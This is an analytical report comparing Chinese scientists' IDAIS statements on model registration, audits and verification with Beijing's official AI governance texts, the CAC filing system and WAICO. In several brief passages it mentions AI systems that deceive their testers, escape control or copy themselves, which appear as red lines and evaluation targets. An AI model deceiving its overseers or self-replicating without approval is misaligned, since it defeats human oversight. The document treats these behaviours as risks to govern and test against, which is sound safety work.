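# Registration, verification and international oversight of AI in Chinese scientists' statements and in Beijing's proposals

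## The scientists, the officials and the texts compared

Since October 2023, some of China's best-known AI scientists have joined foreign colleagues in issuing five statements on the dangers of advanced AI. In one or another of these, the signatories ask governments to register the most capable models, to check whether developers and other states keep their promises, and to set up an international body for the purpose. Over the same years, the Chinese government has made its own proposals, which put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and stress the sovereignty of each state. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The scientists and the officials share much of their vocabulary, and several people are active in both groups. They differ most on how far a government or company must let outsiders in to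 check whether it is telling the truth.

### Some terms

The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models with abilities at or near the highest yet reached. Registration is a duty to tell an authority that a model exists or is in training, and to report specified facts about it. An audit is an independent third party's examination of a developer's systems and records. Verification means checking that a claim or commitment is true without relying on the word of the party being checked. It becomes intrusive when outsiders gain access to sites, chips, records, staff or model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves).

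Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I, and unofficial talks among scientists, scholars and former officials Track II. Both kinds have covered AI. Meaghan Tobin of the New York Times reported that American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them the year before. In a typical Track II exchange, former officials and experts from the two countries met off the record in Beijing in October 2025, for the eighth time, to discuss the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records what they agreed on. Because nothing they sign commits a government, Track II participants can go further than negotiators could, but their texts are poor evidence of what a government would accept.

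### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists' five statements come from a Track II series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Professors Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs. In 2024 the forum was a project of FAR.AI, an American research non-profit.

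IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the full lists of signatories for the first four meetings. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) provides the dates and the Chinese text. In the table, a red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show, or a use that nobody may make of it.

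| Meeting | Date and place | Subject of the statement | Leading Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park | Existential risk, with proposals for registration, audits and red lines | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying; the organisers' records conflict on Zhang Ya-Qin |
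| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people or escape control | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

Yao, the senior figure among the Chinese scientists, is the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He is dean of both Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, and heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on the UN's advisory body on AI.

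Xue Lan and Fu Ying come from policy and diplomacy. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Both work in public and in closed meetings. In April 2026 Xue spoke on Capitol Hill at a session on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

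The Chinese scientists did not all sign the same statements, though writers on the subject tend to treat them as one body. Xue and Fu did not sign the Oxford statement, which has the most direct language on compulsory registration. Zeng signed the first three statements but is not on the Shanghai list. Zhang was in Venice, and IDAIS marks him as a Venice signatory on its participants' page, but he is not on the list under the Venice statement.

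Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but his name is on none of the first four lists of signatories. Two of his researchers, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, did sign in Shanghai. The absence of his name may reflect caution or may mean nothing.

Individuals from Chinese companies also signed. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun, signed in Shanghai.

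These are joint texts. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reprinted the Venice statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), labelling the English text the original and the Chinese text the official translation. Fu, Xue and Zeng took part in Venice remotely, according to the same report. A signature therefore shows what a Chinese participant was willing to accept alongside Bengio, Russell and the others, but not what he or she would have drafted alone, or which clauses the Chinese side proposed, resisted or let pass.

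Accepting a statement is still some evidence of a signatory's views. More than 20 scientists and governance experts came to Ditchley Park in 2023, and Tsinghua AIR recorded that only some of them signed, so attendees did not sign automatically.

### CnAISDA, where the two circles meet

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States and others had set up since late 2023 to study and test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account and draws on dozens of interviews. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety and uses the word for "network", which is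 more accurate because CnAISDA links existing institutions. These include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that advises on policy and technical standards.

The new body overlaps heavily with IDAIS. Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai institute hosted its Paris launch, where both men spoke. Fu announced it there and in a newspaper article, although the body's website does not list her. Singer and colleagues say Zeng helped to build it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua among the leaders on the website. Wei and Xu signed the Shanghai statement, as did a second CAICT official, Hu Naying. The Beijing Academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan, had signed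 in Beijing in 2024. So some of the signatories calling for red lines and international checks work at institutions that the Chinese state funds and consults.

The scientists also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Zhang went further in the FAR.AI press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), where he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS results as a reference in writing policy and regulation. But he is a convener speaking in the organisers' own publicity, and he named no regulation, so his remark is better evidence that the scientists have access to officials than that they influence policy.

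It is unclear how far CnAISDA speaks for the government. Fu wrote that its founders had government support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not determine the exact relationship, and suggested that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, might be the sponsor. A month later, at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Huo Fupeng, the director of a centre under that commission, said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and its chief executive signed the IDAIS Shanghai statement.) Huo was speaking at a full session on development and safety hosted by CnAISDA. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reported that Shanghai's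 executive vice mayor also spoke there.

CnAISDA can host international meetings with the government's blessing, but nothing in its known structure lets it commit the government to anything. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, although some of its members ran evaluations. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* adds that the website listed ten "experts" without giving their roles and that nobody had announced a director. CnAISDA's main work has been to represent China in conversations abroad. Tsinghua I-AIIG reported that it hosted more than 70 participants at a later workshop, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies.

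The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is also useful because it comes from many of the same people, with no foreign co-signatories. Its drafters treated the United Nations as "the central platform for governance consultations" and gave the AI safety institutes a supporting role in dialogue and the exchange of good practice. They kept the idea of red lines, asked for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and wanted the international community to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models.

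The Paris document omits model registration, independent audits and checks on other states' claims. The nearest thing to them is a wish for shared "safety testing and validation platforms", listed as a form of help to developing countries. Five months earlier in Venice, Yao and Xue had signed a statement that included all three. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since a body that represents China abroad is less free to make proposals than a professor is. The document does suggest which parts of the IDAIS programme are easy to include in a text with official backing.

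### The official texts

Four Chinese official texts matter for the comparison, and they differ a good deal in who issued them and what force they have.

- **October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative.** The Chinese government issued it as a declaration of its own position; it creates no legal duty for anyone.
- **26 July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan.** The World AI Conference issued it; it is neither a treaty nor a Chinese law or regulation.
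- **July 2026: Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference.** The conference chair issued it, and a chair's statement binds none of the delegations present.
- **16 July 2026: WAICO Agreement.** States signed it in Shanghai; it is a treaty, with legal force for the states that become parties.

The 2023 Initiative appeared in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting and a few weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It is the baseline for Beijing's position because the government issued it directly.

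The Action Plan is harder to weigh. The World AI Conference is China's flagship AI event, and the premier, Li Qiang, opened it in 2025. Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), which reprints the Chinese text, lists the conference and its high-level meeting on AI governance as the issuer. Concordia AI noted that the plan has detailed provisions on safety, but that the central government did not issue it directly and no government body has been publicly assigned to carry it out. The conference had produced a similar text a year earlier, which the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published as the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). Readers can safely take such documents as language that Beijing is comfortable with, but they are weak evidence that it intends to do any particular thing. The same caution applies to the Chair's Statement.

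The WAICO Agreement is a treaty, unlike the conference documents. Li proposed the organisation on behalf of the Chinese government at the 2025 conference, when even the choice of Shanghai as headquarters was tentative (Geopolitechs, 2025). Less than a year later, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) announced the signing. The 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Because a treaty sets out its parties' obligations to one another, a missing inspection clause is more significant there than in a conference document, whose drafters had no obligations to define.

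WAICO is also in some tension with the government's insistence on the United Nations as the main channel for AI rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing ceremony, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the new organisation as outside the UN system.

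## Registration of frontier models

People in this debate use "registration" to mean at least three different things. In a service filing, a company gives a national regulator details of a product before offering it to the public. China has had a filing system for generative AI since August 2023. A frontier-model register would list the most powerful models, whether or not the public can use them. Developers would have to register a model once it passed a threshold of capability or training compute. In an international exchange of declarations, each government would tell the others, or a common body, which large models its developers were training.

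Beijing has set up a filing system for AI services. The scientists called for a register of frontier models in 2023, and in Venice a year later they proposed something closer to an international exchange of information.

### What the scientists asked for

The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 put compulsory registration first among their recommendations for domestic law. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains both the English and Chinese texts. The signatories wanted "mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use" of any model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Read literally, this means a developer would have to register a model even if it never released it. A cloud company that sold access to somebody else's model would also have to register, as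 would a firm that downloaded an open model, adapted it and ran it on its own machines.

The signatories were much vaguer about what a register entry should contain. They asked separately that developers give the authorities comprehensive risk assessments, their risk management policies, and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after deployment. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They did not set the registration threshold, explain how to measure it, or name the office that would keep the register.

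The Chinese text uses the term *qiangzhi zhuce* (强制注册), compulsory registration, rather than *bei'an*, the word for the filings required under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had begun to apply two months earlier. According to both versions, governments currently lack the visibility that registration would give them. Besides Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, the signatories included Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and all four presumably knew about the new Chinese rules. They were writing about governments in general, not judging Beijing, but their wording suggests that they did not regard the Chinese filing as the registration they were asking for.

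Xue Lan did not sign at Ditchley Park, but he co-authored a paper that makes a similar demand. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, was published in Science in May 2024, and its 25 co-authors also include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law. The paper calls on regulators to require "registration of key information on frontier AI systems and their data sets" throughout each system's life cycle, along with incident reporting and monitoring of supercomputer use. It argues that regulators should not stop, as recent policies had, at reports of voluntary tests shortly before deployment. The requirements would apply to the few most powerful systems and spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. For exceptionally capable future systems, the paper says governments should be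 ready to license development, which includes being able to refuse it.

If registration depends on a capability threshold, a developer starting a training run cannot be sure whether it will have to register the model, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Bengio and colleagues listed predicting capabilities before training among the research problems still to solve. Computing power is a cruder guide to danger, but a developer knows in advance how much it will use. That may be why Bengio and colleagues paired registration with the monitoring of supercomputers.

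IDAIS's Venice statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), proposes that national AI safety authorities together "commit to implement model registration and disclosures", as well as incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs, fixed in advance, that trigger a response). An international body would ensure that states did so. Each state would keep its own register and be obliged to the others to do so.

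The signatories came closest to proposing an international exchange of information in a passage about research. They hoped that future methods might let states check one another's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". The phrase presupposes that states would make such declarations, but the signatories did not specify who would receive them, how large a run would have to be to require one, or whether states would share the contents of their national registers.

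*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by a group of mostly Western researchers, proposes that developers send safety-critical information to government and to other developers, while independent experts receive the key facts and advise both. The Chinese signatories have published fewer such detailed proposals under their own names. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang Ya-Qin put the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at "medium", up from "low", and complained that global governance lagged behind the technology. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports these warnings but no scheme for registering models.

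### How China's filing works

The system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Collin Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, stresses that they regulate the service and not the model. They apply to generative AI offered to the public in China and exclude research and internal tools. Under Article 17, a service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it launches. This covers services that could sway public opinion or move people to act together, which includes most chatbots.

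The provider starts with its local internet office. If the service runs on a model that nobody has filed before, the CAC completes the filing. If the company has only built an application that calls an already filed model through an API (an interface through which one program queries another), the local office records it in a lighter procedure called *dengji*, which, confusingly, also translates as "registration".

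In July 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI regulation, described the testing on the podcast behind ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The company runs a set of tests, submits the results, and gives the CAC accounts and API access so officials can try the model. At least historically, it has not had to hand over the weights. The overwhelming majority of the work concerns political material, social issues and other content that Chinese censorship covers. The required tests did not include cyberattack skills. Hogue-Spears adds that during inspections regulators also collect information on training data, how the algorithm works and safety controls.

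The CAC can refuse, or at least withhold its acceptance, and a company may not launch without it. According to Sheehan, companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while officials wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals, which were "essentially licenses at the time". He thinks the procedure has since become more like registration, burdensome but seldom ending in outright refusal. Outsiders cannot count the refusals because the CAC's latest notice gives only the number of services accepted.

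That notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026 and that local offices had recorded a further 955 applications built on filed models. On 30 June the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In April 2025 only 346 services had filed. The additions in September and October included three services that run on mobile phones and one designed to interact with users as a human would.

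Providers must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so the public can check that a chatbot is on file. Finding out how it performed in tests is much harder. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had published safety results that the firm could match to them, and nine of those had results out by the day of launch. The companies may well have tested more in private, and the CAC may have seen the results.

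Companies also do not file every model. Sheehan noted that they do not repeat the full battery of tests for each new version, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have far fewer models on file than they offer for download. The CAC's list therefore contains many applications but rather few models, the reverse of a frontier-model register.

### What changed in 2026

Chinese testers began to look at more dangerous capabilities, though mostly outside the filing. In February CAICT, the state think tank, released a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark tests. According to AI Safety in China, it added a "frontier safety" section on deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. The tests CAICT then announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics, and its published results leave out the companies' names. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators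 target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported a new state-led benchmark that addressed data leaks and hallucinations.

The national standards committee for the field, TC260, set up an AI safety working group in March under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One of its priorities is a scheme for grading security risks, which reached the draft stage in July, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). The scheme grades applications, not models.

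Changes within the filing system were smaller and more practical. Sheehan said the CAC's clean-up campaign on AI applications led to the developer MiniMax having to add safeguards against generating malicious code. He expected the CAC to add cyber tests to its existing pre-release procedure. In September, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks.

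Export policy may produce something closer to a frontier-model register. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, described talks between officials and companies about restrictions or licences for frontier models, including open-weight ones. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options then ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. By the end of October China had new AI export controls, which AI Safety in China judged "not the end of open weight". If the controls apply model by model, the Ministry of Commerce will need to know what a model can do before it leaves the country, which the CAC's filing has never required.

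The drafts of a general AI law are more ambitious but have no official standing. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023, and scholars began writing their own versions, which drew early comment in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). Two groups still lead the field, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and one around the China University of Political Science and Law. This spring the CASS group outlined a fourth version of its model law, which would require developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) to monitor and assess extreme risks throughout the model's life cycle. These duties would begin before release, a stage the present rules do not cover, but a developer could fulfill them without telling the state that the model existed.

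Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS drafting, has also argued that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, as AI Safety in China reported in late 2025. He did not present this as an argument for registration, but in practice it is one, because the State Council can suspend only the projects it knows about.

Two other legal scholars, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University, came closer to recommending a register. They pointed out that China has no adequate means of assessing open-source models or tracking their spread, and proposed a permanent risk assessment centre that would sort models into tiers by capability and reach.

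None of this is close to becoming law. The legislature's plans have grown vaguer since 2023, but according to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan, who leads the other drafting group, interprets the new wording as a shift towards amending many laws at once. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI that puts no new duty on developers. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a November story on the news aggregator AiSeek, reports that officials are preparing standards that would apply from the development stage. It gives no timetable, and an aggregator is a weak source for such a large change.

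### One model under three schemes

The table follows a very capable model through a year. An imaginary company in Hangzhou trains it, uses it internally for a few months, publishes the weights and then opens a chatbot. The entries for the register and the international exchange are interpretations of short clauses, and a real law would settle many points that the scientists left open.

| Event | China's service filing, as it stands | Frontier-model register (Oxford statement, 2024 paper) | International exchange (Venice) |
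|---|---|---|---|
| January: training begins | No duty | Entry on the model and its data sets, if the company expects to pass the threshold | The Chinese government declares the run, if it counts as significant |
| April: staff start using the model | No duty | Updated entry, with a risk assessment and predictions of behaviour | No separate duty |
| July: the company publishes the weights | No duty for the release itself; probably an informal warning to the CAC | Updated entry; anyone who copies or adapts the model must register too | No separate duty |
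| August: the chatbot opens | Security assessment, algorithm filing, content tests and test accounts; then a public filing number | Updated entry, with results from outside tests | No separate duty |
| October: a foreign firm adapts the weights | No duty unless the firm serves the Chinese public | The firm registers its version with its own government | That government should have a register, because all participating states should |

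The CAC's formal file begins in August, seven months later than it would have under a frontier-model register. Publishing the weights in July would not have changed that. In an article in Science, Chinese lawyers and industry experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that the country's rules bind service providers and exempt research and open-sourcing. According to AI Safety in China, the same group suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that Beijing may move that way.

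Oversight is tighter in practice than in the written rules. Kevin Xu, who appeared with Sheehan on ChinaTalk, said that no Chinese company had ever released a model to the public without first notifying the regulator or registering it. Sheehan recalled that, a year or two earlier, the CAC was calling in companies' policy staff every week. A developer that surprised its regulator would be taking a serious risk, so the CAC probably hears of an important release well before the developer files anything. But an informal conversation with a regulator leaves no registry entry that another ministry, let alone another state, could consult.

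If the company never releases the model, and instead uses it to write its own software and help design its successor, the filing rules would never give the CAC any information about it. The Oxford clause would still require the company to register, because it covers both creation and use. Under the Venice plan, the Chinese government would declare the training run if it was big enough, but it could not learn of the run from the CAC's filings. An international exchange therefore needs each country to have a frontier-model register or some other way of monitoring data centres. Verification would also be needed to check that the register's entries are true.

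### The claim that China already has registration

Some Chinese experts are irritated by foreign lectures on this subject, with some justification. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many of them feel China has a fairly comprehensive system spanning several agencies and layers of the industry, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. They question why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety.

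They are right about compulsion. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme, under which developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days of access before release, and it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Washington can therefore act suddenly, but developers there have no standing duty to file. China has had such a duty for three years. Its officials also test models, and its companies are used to waiting for them to do so.

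The difficulty is that China's filing duty applies to services that the public will use and that might affect opinion. A company must therefore file a weak chatbot with a million users, but need not file a model that can break into computer networks if it stays in the laboratory. Chinese tests have a similar focus. CAICT observed in a November 2025 report, summarised by AI Safety in China, that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Enforcement has also had a similar focus. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to labelling rules for AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

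A better defence of the Chinese system is that regulators could easily extend it. Hogue-Spears argues that they could add disclosure of cyber and autonomous capabilities to the existing filing without a new legal theory. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk that FAR.AI published, likewise argues that they could ask developers to cover biological weapons in the self-assessments they already submit to the algorithm registry. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, non-binding guidance from September 2025, offers a rough official scale that grades systems partly by their level of intelligence.

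This is persuasive for models that reach the public but not for models that stay in-house, because their developers never file with the CAC and so would not be asked the new questions. Closing that gap would mean changing the trigger for the duty from offering a service to creating a model, but Chinese experts promote the exemption for research as one of the features that make the current rules friendly to innovation. The scientists' register and the CAC's filing could share forms, testers and an office. Their main difference is the trigger, and no Chinese authority has proposed changing the CAC's, unless the standards that AiSeek describes turn out to do so.

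### Sharing filings abroad

No known Chinese official text proposes sending the CAC's filings, or anything like them, to other governments or an international body. Foreigners can read the CAC's public notices, but these list services and their filing numbers, not capabilities.

The Chinese proposals closest to registration come from experts and concern testing. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, issued a report led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It proposed a UN-centred arrangement for cross-border early warning, with shared evaluation tools and testing platforms. At the first meeting of TC260's new working group, Zhou Bowen called for work towards countries recognising each other's evaluation results. Under either scheme, governments would have to share some information about particular models, but they would not learn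 about models that developers had not submitted for testing.

The US and Chinese governments are discussing something narrower still. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under such a system, each government would learn of a dangerous model in the other country only after an incident.

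## Verification of what developers and states claim

A register can be inaccurate because a company can understate what its model can do or leave out a training run, and a government that has promised to keep a register can let it lapse. The IDAIS signatories asked for independent checks on developers at their first meeting, in 2023, and by the third they wanted states to be able to check one another. In their most recent statement, from April 2026, they asked for much less.

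### Models, developers and states

Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus. Testers check the model by giving it tasks that such a novice would need help with. An auditor checks the developer by finding out whether it ran the tests it described on the version it released, and whether the safeguards it advertised are switched on. Other governments check a state by finding out whether it stops its companies from releasing models that fail, and whether any laboratory on its territory is training an undisclosed model.

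A good result for a model, its developer or its government does not carry over to the other two. A model may pass every test even though its developer lied about how it was trained, and an honest company may work in a country whose government breaks its promises.

Computer scientists mostly use "verification" to mean checking the model. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), an agenda for safety research, used the word for assessing whether a system works as specified, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) kept that meaning. Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee for the 2026 edition, and people from CAICT, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. Diplomats use "verification" to mean checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Chinese has separate terms for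 the two, *yanzheng* (验证) for the engineer's check and *hecha* (核查) for the arms-control kind. The Chinese participants' involvement in the Singapore documents therefore shows that they support testing models, but not whether they would accept foreign inspectors.

The table sorts the requests in the five IDAIS statements by what they would check.

| Statement | The model | The developer | The state |
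|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Proof to regulators, during training and before release, that it will not cross red lines | Independent audits of information security and model safety | Nothing |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs | Burden of proof on the developer, with no auditor named | International audit of each country's rules |
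| Venice, September 2024 | Safety case above set thresholds; monitoring after release | Audits with access to staff, systems and records | Later, checks on other states' claims, including declared training runs |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety evaluations, attempts to break the safeguards, monitoring | A duty to give assurance of safety | Red lines that others can verify, with a body to coordinate |
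| London, April 2026 | Tests before release above set levels of cyberattack skill | Early access for authorities to models with possible biological risks | Nothing |

In the English version of the Oxford statement, developers "should" demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross red lines. The Chinese version, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published alongside it, is stricter, saying that developers *must* prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which is close to a licence.

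The idea of checking states first appears in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting. It proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on whether its regulations met a common standard, "as determined by an international audit". The audit would examine laws and would not require anyone to enter a data centre, so a country with excellent laws but no enforcement might pass.

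The Beijing signatories also saw that testing proves little if a model can deceive the people testing it, a problem that has since become pressing. One of their red lines forbids any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

### The Venice plan

FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, described the Venice meeting as a search for ways to enforce the Beijing red lines. The resulting IDAIS statement is the most detailed document on verification that leading Chinese scientists have signed.

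The plan starts with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A developer does only limited testing below these thresholds, but above them it must make a "high-confidence safety case", which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For a sufficiently advanced system, the case should also cover the company, including its incentives and who is accountable for mistakes.

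The signatories were in effect demanding a kind of proof that scientists could not yet provide, which explains why research takes up a third of their plan. An engineer certifying an aircraft can start from measured failure rates for its parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network. The signatories conceded that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

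States should require developers to test regularly for worrying capabilities. Independent third parties should audit the results before release, with enough access to "staff, systems and records" to verify what the developer claims. This verification is intrusive, although the auditors work under the developer's own government. For models above the thresholds, states could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

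The signatories suggested that oversight continue after release, with continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and checks during operation that the assumptions in the safety case still hold. A model run in conditions that the safety case did not cover would shut down safely. Countries might design such schemes differently but should work towards recognising each other's.

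To develop the missing verification methods, the signatories proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds that would grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. Many governments and philanthropists would contribute, so that no single country owned the resulting tools. Researchers would look for ways to check that a company's evaluation results are genuine and that the safeguards in its safety case are in place, without exposing its secrets.

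States check each other only after this. The same methods "may" in future let one state verify another's safety claims, including what it declares about large training runs. The plan's wording weakens at each step. Developers *must* show that their systems are safe, states *should* mandate audits and *could* require expert approval, and verification between states *may* follow. The order makes technical sense, because a government that cannot check its own companies has nothing reliable to show a foreign one. It also made the plan easier to sign, since the most sensitive step has no date or commitment.

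Two years later, little of even the domestic part exists. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and that most such efforts remained voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to that report. In China, 22 companies have signed a set of safety commitments, promoted by CAICT, that cover safety teams, testing and transparency. According to Concordia AI, a website lists 43 ways in which companies put the commitments into practice, but the entries are too generic to show what any one company does; an auditor would have few specific claims to check.

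### Red lines that others can check

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the emphasis moved from auditing developers to defining red lines. According to the IDAIS summary, the second of the meeting's three demands was for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's account adds that the red lines should concern what a system does.

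The 2024 Beijing list of red lines forbade AI systems to "unduly increase" their power and influence, but two honest inspectors could disagree about what counts as "unduly". The list also forbade a system to copy itself without explicit human approval, which an inspector can test by giving the system the means to copy itself and watching whether it does. Red lines that can be verified are therefore narrower, and some of the things the scientists fear most are hard to state in that form.

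The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 leading models against them. This is serious work on checking models, but it gives no one a way to check the laboratory or the Chinese government.

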